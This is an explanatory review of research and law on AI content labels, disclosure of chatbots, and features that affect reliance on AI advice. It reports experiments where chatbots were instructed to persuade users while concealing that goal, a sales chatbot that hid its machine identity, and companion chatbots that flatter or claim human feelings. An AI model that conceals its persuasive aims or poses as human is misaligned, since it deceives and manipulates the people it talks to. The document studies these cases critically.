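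This result depends on the mix of posts. Half of the AI-made pictures came with true claims, so the label contained no information about truth, and relying on it could not improve people's judgements. The researchers had to rewrite captions to get enough true posts with AI-made pictures. In a feed where such pictures mostly illustrate falsehoods, relying on the label would improve people's judgements. It becomes less useful as more people use AI pictures for ordinary purposes.

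The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes another study, in which AI labels raised the credibility of false content about science and lowered trust in correct information. The lower trust in correct information agrees with the result for pictures, but the higher credibility of false content contradicts it. Some readers may associate AI with expertise on technical subjects. Until other researchers reproduce the increase in credibility, it is weaker evidence than the repeated finding that labels reduce belief in AI-made falsehoods.

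### What a missing label suggests

When some items in a feed carry a warning, people may find the others more credible. Psychologists first described this "implied truth effect" for fact-checkers' warnings, where readers assumed that a story without one had passed a check. Explaining the labelling policy to participants does not remove the effect, according to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

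When a platform labels AI-made posts, viewers can infer from a missing label that a human made the post and that the post is true. The first inference is unreliable, as in the picture feed described earlier. If AI made 30 of 100 posts and the platform labels 18 of them, 12 of the 82 unlabelled posts, or about 15%, are AI-made.

Labelling 18 out of 30 is realistic. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded AI-made files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which labelled 61% of those with standard provenance signals. The platforms labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified among posts on sensitive subjects such as war and politics.

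A missing label is even weaker evidence that a post is true. Suppose 15 of the 30 AI-made posts and 10 of the 70 human-made ones are false. What readers can infer about truth from the labels then depends on who avoids them.

| Which AI-made posts get the 18 labels | False among 18 labelled posts | False among 82 unlabelled posts |
|---|---|---|
| True and false ones equally often | 9 (50%) | 16 (20%) |
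| Mostly true ones, because people who post falsehoods avoid labels | 5 (28%) | 20 (24%) |

In the second case, a label is almost no guide to whether a post is true, and 20 of the 25 false posts are unlabelled, which might lead viewers to trust them more. Complete labelling would not solve the problem either, because 10 of the 70 unlabelled posts would still be false, even though all 70 would be human-made.

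It is not yet clear how strongly AI labels produce this effect. It could explain the increased belief in false claims with human-made pictures, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that labels may instead draw people's attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as a real photograph with a misleading caption. Altay and Gilardi found no comparable spillover for headlines. People may respond differently to text and pictures, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

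### Labels about origin and labels about harm

A platform could instead label content for its potential to mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans, each of whom saw one post with a misleading AI-made picture. In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by a modest 0.14 standard deviations. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, although the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" was not statistically significant. In the second, a label stating that the picture was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

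The labels differed more in their effect on sharing. "AI-Generated" did not significantly change participants' stated willingness to share the post in either experiment, whereas the other labels in the first experiment reduced it. People share things for amusement as well as accuracy, and they may find a picture just as funny when they know AI made it.

Every picture in these experiments was misleading, so any fall in belief counted as an improvement. On a real platform, origin labels also go on harmless and accurate posts, and the results of Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that the labels make those posts less credible. Harm labels avoid this problem if people apply them correctly, but they take longer to apply. Software can read an AI mark in a fraction of a second, while someone has to find out whether the high street really flooded. Harm labels will therefore cover fewer posts and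 leave more falsehoods unlabelled, which increases the risk of the implied truth effect. It makes sense to use both, with a plain origin label where only the origin is known and an added warning where someone has established that the post misleads.

More detailed origin labels might reduce the guesswork about what the AI did. For *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), LeeYouk and Karahalios built a system in which creators record how and why they used AI and mark the altered parts of a picture. The 15 viewers who tried it used these records to judge posts, but a good record did not always make them trust what the picture showed. This is desirable, because an honest account of how someone made a picture does not show that the event happened. But the sample was very small, and creators who want to deceive would have little reason to fill in the records. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content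 Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), an experiment with 105 people, participants found more detailed labels more transparent, but the added detail did not change how much they engaged with the pictures.

### Likes and shares on real platforms

Field evidence mostly concerns engagement, since platforms record likes and shares but not beliefs. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform required disclosure of AI-generated content. The data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts (Science Says, *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*). Posts with a disclosure received about 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one, and about 7% less engagement overall (Sherlock Communications, *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*). The two groups of posts may differ in ways this comparison misses, but Carney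 and colleagues also found lower engagement in eight experiments.

This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that "AI-Generated" left willingness to share unchanged. Wittenberg and colleagues' estimates were slightly negative and too imprecise to exclude a small drop, and answering a survey question differs from making a decision on TikTok. The type of content also matters. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, ran two online experiments with labelled Instagram profiles. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, reports that engagement fell most for emotional content. By contrast, Lau, in *This Video Was Made by AI*, describes a study in which disclosure increased engagement with short videos while lowering their perceived quality.

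Carney and colleagues attribute the drop in the TikTok result to viewers feeling less personal connection with the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Doubts about quality did not explain it, and the result does not mean that viewers had become better at avoiding falsehoods. An honest creator with an accurate video would see the same drop as a dishonest one, while a creator who hides the use of AI would avoid it.

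Unlabeled AI content does not seem to put audiences off. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports that AI writing on LinkedIn correlates with more engagement. This does not show causation, and the evidence comes from a different platform and from text instead of video. Still, creators who see more engagement when they use AI and less when they disclose it have a clear reason to use AI without disclosing it.

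### Which aims a label serves

Labels are good at telling people where content came from. Most people believe them, and participants in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues found labels that mentioned AI more helpful for understanding how a picture was made than labels that only called it false or misleading. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 76% of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms. Labels are therefore worth providing even if they change no one's mind.

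A specific warning is worth putting on a known deepfake because it can remove half or more of the damage, though the person in the video may still need the platform to take it down. Labels have shown no measurable protection against persuasive arguments. They are also poor at separating true posts from false ones, because whether AI made a post doesn't determine whether it is true. To help with that, a label would have to make people check the claim, and there is little evidence that it can. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite a study in which detailed disclosures about AI in news articles led readers to check sources more often, but also lowered their trust and their willingness to subscribe.

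## Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

A customer who types a complaint into a shop's chat window may be writing to an employee, a chatbot, or an employee who forwards a chatbot's replies. The EU, New York and California now require a notice in some of these cases. The notice usually appears before the first reply, in words such as "You are interacting with an AI system", and some laws require operators to repeat it. It does not cover how reliable the system is or what its operator wants from the conversation.

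### Chatbots and agents in the EU

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission, one purpose of this duty is to avoid over-reliance. The duty covers chatbots, voice assistants and companion robots, but not an employee who drafts a reply with AI, reviews it properly and sends it. A company that lets a chatbot answer customers must still tell them so, even if an employee could step in.

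The notice must come no later than the start of the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions, a hidden watermark or a vague name such as "assistant" is not enough. One prominent notice usually suffices, partly because people stop noticing banners they see too often. The Commission expects reminders where the risks are greater, for instance with children, companion chatbots, or financial and health advice. The system must also disclose that it is a machine whenever someone asks or seems confused.

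AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will deal with people, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with them. A restaurant owner who receives an email from an AI agent making a booking should therefore learn whom the agent is acting for, which an ordinary chatbot notice would not include.

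Providers can omit the notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission accepts this exception only where there is "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot does not, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. Systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent, are also exempt, but a police chatbot through which the public reports crimes still needs the notice.

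### Companion chatbots in New York and California

Since 5 November 2025, New York has regulated AI companions, which can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to tell all users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of a conversation, though they need not give this opening notice more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the conversation continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The law does not cover systems that businesses use solely for customer service.

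California has had a general bot law since July 2019. It forbids using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability.

A separate Californian law, SB 243, has covered companion chatbots since January 2026. According to the text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), operators must notify most users only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. They must always notify users they know to be minors, and remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An early version of the bill, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required an opening notice and reminders for every user, as New York's law does. Of the two states, only California lets injured users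 sue (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*).

In September 2026 California adopted stricter rules for children in SB 1119, or Adam's Law. Operators that admit children will have to repeat the AI notice periodically during long conversations, in language that suits a child. By default, children will be limited to an hour of chat at a time and two hours a day, so a reminder every three hours would rarely appear.

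The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The bill also deletes the old rules for minors and does not postpone that deletion (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). California therefore seems to require no reminders for minors in the first half of 2027, although it still requires the notice for people who would otherwise be misled.

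| Law | Applies from | Who must receive a notice | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Anyone dealing directly with AI, unless this is obvious | In riskier settings, according to the Commission |
| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | All users of AI companions | At least every three hours |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Users who would otherwise be misled, and all known minors | At least every three hours for known minors, apparently until the end of 2026 |
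| California SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 for notices | Children | Periodically in long conversations |

### The ban on manipulative techniques

A notice does not make a manipulative system lawful. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some practices whether or not the provider discloses the use of AI. Its ban on manipulation applies only if a system meets all of these conditions:

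1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

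The harm condition excludes many everyday cases of inflated trust. Suppose a shop's chatbot poses as an employee and persuades a customer to buy a €10 accessory. This may break consumer law, which forbids misleading commercial practices, but a €10 loss is hardly significant harm. If the same pretence led a pensioner to put their savings into a worthless investment, the ban could apply. Article 5 also prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, subject to the same harm threshold.

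A provider can violate the ban by distorting people's behaviour unintentionally, but only if the technique it uses is subliminal, manipulative or deceptive. A chatbot whose cheerful manner makes customers believe it a little too readily is unlikely to meet these conditions, so the ban leaves most trust manipulation, in the broad sense used here, to other measures.

### Persuasion when people know it is a machine

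Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested notices in live conversations during the week before Article 50 began to apply. They asked 1,500 British adults for their views on one of 60 policy issues, had them chat with an AI that argued for one side, and then asked again. For every participant, the chatbot had the same instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Only the notice on the screen varied.

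| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label before the chat and a banner throughout | 13.1 |
| The same, plus the chatbot's position, method and instruction to conceal its goal | 6.3 |

The plain label made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it afterwards. It gave them no new information, because at least 98% of each group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to a chatbot.

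A mistaken belief about who is speaking may matter little when the arguments are good. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite Boissin and colleagues (2025), who found that conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking to a human.

Disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions, by contrast, halved its influence. Participants who saw them argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. The experiment does not show whether they judged the arguments more accurately, because it did not compare true claims with false ones. The estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 issues. That would fit with people discounting everything the chatbot wrote, but it is weak evidence because the statistical method pulls the estimates for individual issues towards the average.

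Participants who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health authority with an accurate message might face the same reaction if it used a chatbot to persuade people. A dishonest campaign could publish false instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to the disclosures.

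### Purchases from a hidden chatbot

A notice can matter much more when people would otherwise take the machine for a human. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which either a chatbot or a human made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%.

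Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were more curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The chatbot was equally competent with or without the notice, so the notice did not help customers judge the offer on its merits. But people may reasonably want to know whether a human is trying to sell them something, and some customers who were not told may have bought because they trusted what they thought was a person. The experiment does not show whether buying was a mistake. It also predates the widespread use of chatbots, and the drop in sales was smaller among customers who had used AI before, so a notice might reduce sales less today.

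Disclosing the chatbot later in the call also reduced the drop, but EU law now requires disclosure by the start of the interaction.

### Reminders and lonely users

People who choose a companion chatbot generally know that it is a machine, so a reminder gives most of them no new information. It might still interrupt an absorbing conversation and make the relationship feel less human. The closest evidence comes from the British experiment, where the banner stayed on the screen throughout the chat and did not make participants feel less warmly towards the chatbot. But those conversations were about politics and lasted at most six exchanges, so they are weak evidence about the effect of reminders over months of intimate conversation.

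Reminders might also harm lonely users. Someone who turns to a companion because nobody else will listen may find comfort in feeling heard. A message that no human is there could take away some of that comfort without giving them anyone else to talk to, and it could arrive when they are in distress. The seriousness of this risk depends partly on how much the companion helps.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews evidence that AI companions can help their users. In one study, an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another, 3% of users of the companion app Replika reported that it had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. But in a third, participants who texted a randomly chosen peer every day had a larger drop in loneliness than those who texted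 an AI, though the human pairs had briefly met beforehand.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively, and that the chatbots did not seem to make up for a lack of support offline. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion, so this correlation does not show that the chatbots make people unhappy.

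None of these findings comes from a direct test of reminders, so the harm is plausible but unmeasured. The wording could matter. A suggestion to take a break, or a direct connection to a crisis line for someone in danger, gives the user something to do next, unlike New York's required statement that the user is not communicating with a human.

### Making chatbots less human-like

Designers can also avoid making a system seem human. SB 1119 takes this approach for children. From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent companion chatbots from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. The measures must also address simulated romantic interest, claims to understand the child through a special relationship, excessive flattery and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

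These rules apply to the whole conversation, so they may affect users who would ignore a notice at the top of the screen. Some are easy to test. An auditor can repeatedly ask a chatbot whether it is conscious and count the answers that break the rule. It is harder to decide when praise is "disproportionate to the context", since a child who has just solved a difficult problem may deserve a lot of it.

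In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, warmth seemed to make participants more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Removing human-like cues may therefore reduce reliance in general without helping people recognise errors. That would be useful where people trust a system too much, but less useful where they already reject good advice.

### Why people hide their use of AI

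Notices work only if those who use AI provide them, and those who do can lose others' trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people and organisations, including professors, managers, analysts, creative workers and investment funds, that did or did not disclose using AI. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed it, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and across the different wordings tested. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) attributes this loss of trust to lower perceived legitimacy and notes that it occurred even when participants already suspected AI use.

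Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. Hiding it is therefore a gamble. If disclosure costs an amount of trust *d*, exposure costs *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*, hiding costs less on average when

p × e < d

If exposure costs twice as much as disclosure, for instance, hiding pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%.

Without disclosure, people may have little chance of recognizing AI-written text. Dibia cites experiments in which 4,600 participants distinguished AI-written self-descriptions from human ones only 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Dibia also describes work by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who applied AI detection to 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction on Amazon. Books with substantial amounts of detected AI text had reached top sales ranks, and none carried a disclosure.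 Detectors make mistakes, but the lack of disclosure would be harmless only if they were wrong about all these books.

Unproven suspicion that AI wrote a book may also do little harm to its rating. In Dibia's own sample of 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers, 4.4% suggested that AI had written the book. One book still averaged 4.1 stars even though half of its critical reviews suggested this.

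Voluntary disclosure therefore penalises people who are honest about using AI and rewards those who hide it successfully. Readers also learn little about anyone who discloses nothing. A legal duty to disclose does not remove the penalty for honesty, and without enforcement it leaves the incentive to hide almost unchanged. Inspections and fines can make exposure more likely and more damaging, until hiding AI use is no longer worth the risk.

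The penalty may not apply everywhere. In the British chatbot experiment, the plain AI label did not make the chatbot seem colder or lead participants to judge the campaign more harshly. People may object less to a chatbot that is openly a machine than to a professor who gives a machine work they expected the professor to do. Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and considered it accurate. Dibia describes research in which distrust of AI-written content arose where it was mixed with human writing. This suggests that the penalty might shrink where everyone assumes AI was involved, though a notice would also give people less information there.

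## Warnings, uncertainty, explanations and sources

Someone who knows that an answer comes from a machine still has to decide whether to accept it. Designers can help by adding a warning, an indication of uncertainty, an explanation, links to sources, or a record of how often the system is right. These additions should lead people to check correct answers less and wrong ones more. Their success depends largely on how much work checking takes.

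### Standing warnings

The simplest measure is to put the same disclaimer under every answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared one such disclaimer with two more elaborate designs. They gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and asked them to count by eye the chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of two jars. Participants answered, read advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. Good and bad advice were about equally common.

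One group received plain advice, and a second received the same advice with a reminder to verify it. For a third, the researchers highlighted the words with the lowest model confidence. A fourth saw only an argument or an unfinished calculation, from which they could work out the model's answer. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, any move towards the advice counts as reliance.

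| Version of the advice | Logic: over-reliance | Logic: under-reliance | Jars: over-reliance | Jars: under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Answer only implied | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only design to lower both error rates. Neither drop was clearly significant by itself, but the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted improved significantly. This improvement may be due to chance, because it did not recur with the jars and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. It is also hard to see why showing the same sentence every time would make people accept more of the good advice, unless it made them read more carefully.

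Highlighting cut acceptance of wrong advice on the logic questions by 18 percentage points. Acceptance of right advice also fell, by 14 points, though that drop was not statistically significant. If that drop is real, highlighting would do more harm than good in a system that is right four times out of five. One problem may be that the highlights marked places where the model could easily have chosen another word, which are not necessarily the places where its reasoning failed.

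Because the answer was only implied, people had to work out the advice themselves. In the jar task, many apparently skipped the last step of the calculation and kept their own estimate, whether or not the advice was better.

The whole session took about ten minutes, and people who see the same disclaimer every day may stop reading it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research relevant to the assistants that companies, hospitals and other organizations offer in their own name. They find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, for instance, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took its diagnostic advice.

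Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that such descriptions helped people detect errors in three domains in a study by Cabrera and colleagues. For example, a customer who learns that a chatbot often gets refund rules wrong knows to check its answers about refunds. An organisation that advertises its chatbot as reliable may be reluctant to publish its failures, but a vague disclaimer may not protect it from liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

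### Expressed uncertainty

An AI system can hedge some answers and not others, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", which could in principle help people decide which answers to check. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models’ Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance*, with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, an AI search tool, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one group, some answers began with a first-person hedge, and in another, some began with an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

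Participants who saw no hedges accepted 67% of the wrong answers and rejected 11.5% of the right ones. A group without AI got the same four questions wrong 35% of the time, so the AI's answers nearly doubled the errors. The next table compares hedged and unhedged answers within the two groups that saw both.

| Group | Answers | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | Unhedged | 56.4% | 7.8% |
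| First-person hedges | Hedged | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | Unhedged | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal hedges | Hedged | 52.0% | 16.9% |

Both kinds of hedge made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also somewhat less likely to accept right ones. As with a blanket warning, whether a hedge helps overall depends on how likely the answer is to be right. If a hedge lowers acceptance of wrong answers by *g* points and of right answers by *l* points, it increases the number of correct decisions when the answer's chance of being right is below *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*). For the first-person hedge, *g* is 8.4 points and *l* is 3.0, so it helps when an answer has less than about a 74% chance of being right. For the impersonal hedge, the limit is about 57%. These limits are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. Even so, a developer should hedge only the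 doubtful answers, which requires a model that can identify them. The hedges in the experiment were a poor guide to which answers were doubtful. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Steyvers and colleagues in which matching a model's wording to its internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

First-person hedges also made people less inclined to use the system, while impersonal hedges had no such effect. A company that wants returning customers may therefore prefer impersonal hedges, despite their less favourable trade-off.

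### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually give reasons for an answer without being asked. These reasons support the answer but don't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it, though many people assume they do. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Each of the 308 participants judged answers to eight factual questions, and half of the answers were wrong.

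| What accompanied the answer | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

The over-reliance rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Without supporting material, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

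Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. This increases the number of correct decisions if the system is usually right, but it also lets more errors through. Sources were the only addition that clearly reduced both the acceptance of wrong answers and the rejection of right ones. With sources and an explanation together, people rejected the fewest right answers, but most of the protection against wrong answers disappeared. On these figures, sources alone produce more correct decisions than sources with an explanation only if the system is right less than about 57% of the time. For a more accurate system, the choice depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

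Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Another 45 opened one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source reached the correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. People who open sources may be more careful, so reading them did not necessarily cause the difference.

The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so irrelevant or invented links, which no participant saw, could well increase over-reliance.

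### The cost of checking

Explanations can lead people to accept a wrong answer, even though they ought to help people find the mistake. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) explain this by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. People can accept the advice, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the advice. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking seem worth the effort.

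In a simplified form, checking is worth the trouble if it takes less effort than doing the task oneself and if

effort of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × value of avoiding the error

If advice is wrong 5% of the time, a check finds half of the errors, and each error costs €10, then a check is worth 25 cents on average. That equals one minute of work for someone who values an hour at €15. If checking takes five minutes, that person would do better to accept the advice, even knowing that it is sometimes wrong.

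Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance in harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, but made no difference in easy ones. Over-reliance fell further when the explanations were easier to understand, and it also fell when correct answers earned a larger reward. In the final study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder tasks.

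In many earlier experiments, the explanations saved people almost no work in checking the advice. To check an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer, for example, a person has to read the passage, which is most of the task. A fluent explanation may also make the advice seem less likely to be wrong. That would lower the perceived chance of error, the first factor on the right-hand side of the inequality, without changing the effort on the left, so people would have less reason to check than if they had seen no explanation.

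The account also fits the results for explanations that contradicted themselves. One answer in the experiment by Kim and colleagues included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Rough division shows that Brazil's share is only about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent ones. However, only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed in other ways.

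Not everyone carefully weighs the effort of checking. The answers to most questions people ask a chatbot also can't be verified as easily as the solution to a maze, which anyone can check by following the route. The clicks on sources look like habit, since most people clicked either never or always. Yazan and colleagues likewise found that checking depended much more on the person than on the question.

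### Evidence on the same page

If effort is the obstacle, putting the evidence next to the answer should help. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) put it there in a fact-checking task with 208 people. An AI system judged eight claims true or false and gave its degree of certainty, and participants could open two evidence documents without leaving the page. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

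In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones. The gap is much wider than in the experiment with clickable sources, but the two experiments are hard to compare because choosing "more research" commits a person to less than giving a different answer does, and because participants knew that their task was to assess the AI. Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much that access contributed to the gap.

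Warren and colleagues gave one group reasons for the system's verdict, another group reasons for its uncertainty, and a third group no explanation. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how much people relied on right or wrong verdicts. But when people in the group without explanations opened the evidence, they opened all of it 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People seem to have used the explanations partly as a substitute for the documents, which is convenient, but risky when an explanation is inaccurate.

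The researchers had removed the names of the sources to prevent bias. Some participants then looked for other signs of quality and trusted documents more if they contained statistics. People with easy access to evidence may still judge it poorly.

### Systems that decline to answer

A system can also withhold answers that it rates as unreliable. This reduces harm even if people's judgement stays the same, because they can't accept wrong answers they never see. Suppose that a system gives 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and users accept 70% of the wrong ones. If it withholds 25 recommendations, including 12 of the wrong ones, users will accept 5.6 wrong recommendations instead of 14, although the over-reliance rate is still 70%. Users also lose 13 correct recommendations and have to make 25 decisions alone.

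In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) examined how people respond to an AI system's advice after it has withheld advice. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice every time. The other learned that the system would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, and twice saw the message "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

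Among the participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53% accepted this final advice if the system had sometimes been silent, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among the others, acceptance was 68% and 73% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. Silence seems to have prevented fatigue, since the self-rated experts who always received advice accepted less of it as the session went on and reported more mental effort.

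All the advice was sound, so the experiment measures under-reliance and cannot show whether withholding some advice makes people accept more wrong advice. It might, because a system that indicates when it has nothing useful to offer may seem more trustworthy when it does give advice. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts became more confident in the advice, but their system withheld advice at random. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of withholding advice, because where one group saw no advice, the other received a recommendation that could suggest swapping one good option for another.

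### The quality of the whole system

Before judging single answers, buyers often have to choose which system to use. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for AI systems with 330 people, who made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

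Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw accuracy labels, which were high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones, to simulate bad systems that had done well on a test that did not reflect real use. The labels did not change how often people delegated, but they steered people away from bad systems. This raised the number of correct decisions by about 1.2 out of every ten when three of the ten systems were bad, and by 0.8 when six were. With nine bad systems, there was no clear gain.

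The reason is partly arithmetic. If three systems are bad, eight get a high label and seven of those are good. If nine are bad, four get a high label and only one is good. Someone who picks among these four will be right about 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A useful label can therefore become nearly worthless when most systems are bad.

Another group also saw a data-quality label that identified with certainty the one good system among nine bad ones. With this full disclosure, they almost always avoided the bad systems but delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Through this under-reliance, they lost the equivalent of about five correct answers out of 30.

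Information about a system can also change how much people rely on it, even when that information has little to do with the system's quality. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), some of the 149 Indian and American participants saw a chart of an AI writing assistant's values. Those who saw it let the AI write about 20% less of their essays, although most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart. The essays had no right or wrong answers, so the result does not show whether the participants' judgement improved.

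### What a designer can conclude

A designer who can add only one feature should probably make the evidence easy to inspect, ideally by showing the relevant passage beside the claim it supports. A link to the source also helps, but less. Explanations are riskier, because users like them and they can make users more likely to accept wrong answers. They are most useful when checking them takes less time than solving the problem. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions in an answer, which would give readers something specific to check.

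Hedges and abstention help only to the extent that the system can detect its own doubtful answers. A standing disclaimer takes little effort to add, but it doesn't justify leaving out other measures. Because the same design had different effects on logic questions and on a task with jars of beans, designers need to test their choice on the actual task, using planted errors and measuring both error rates.

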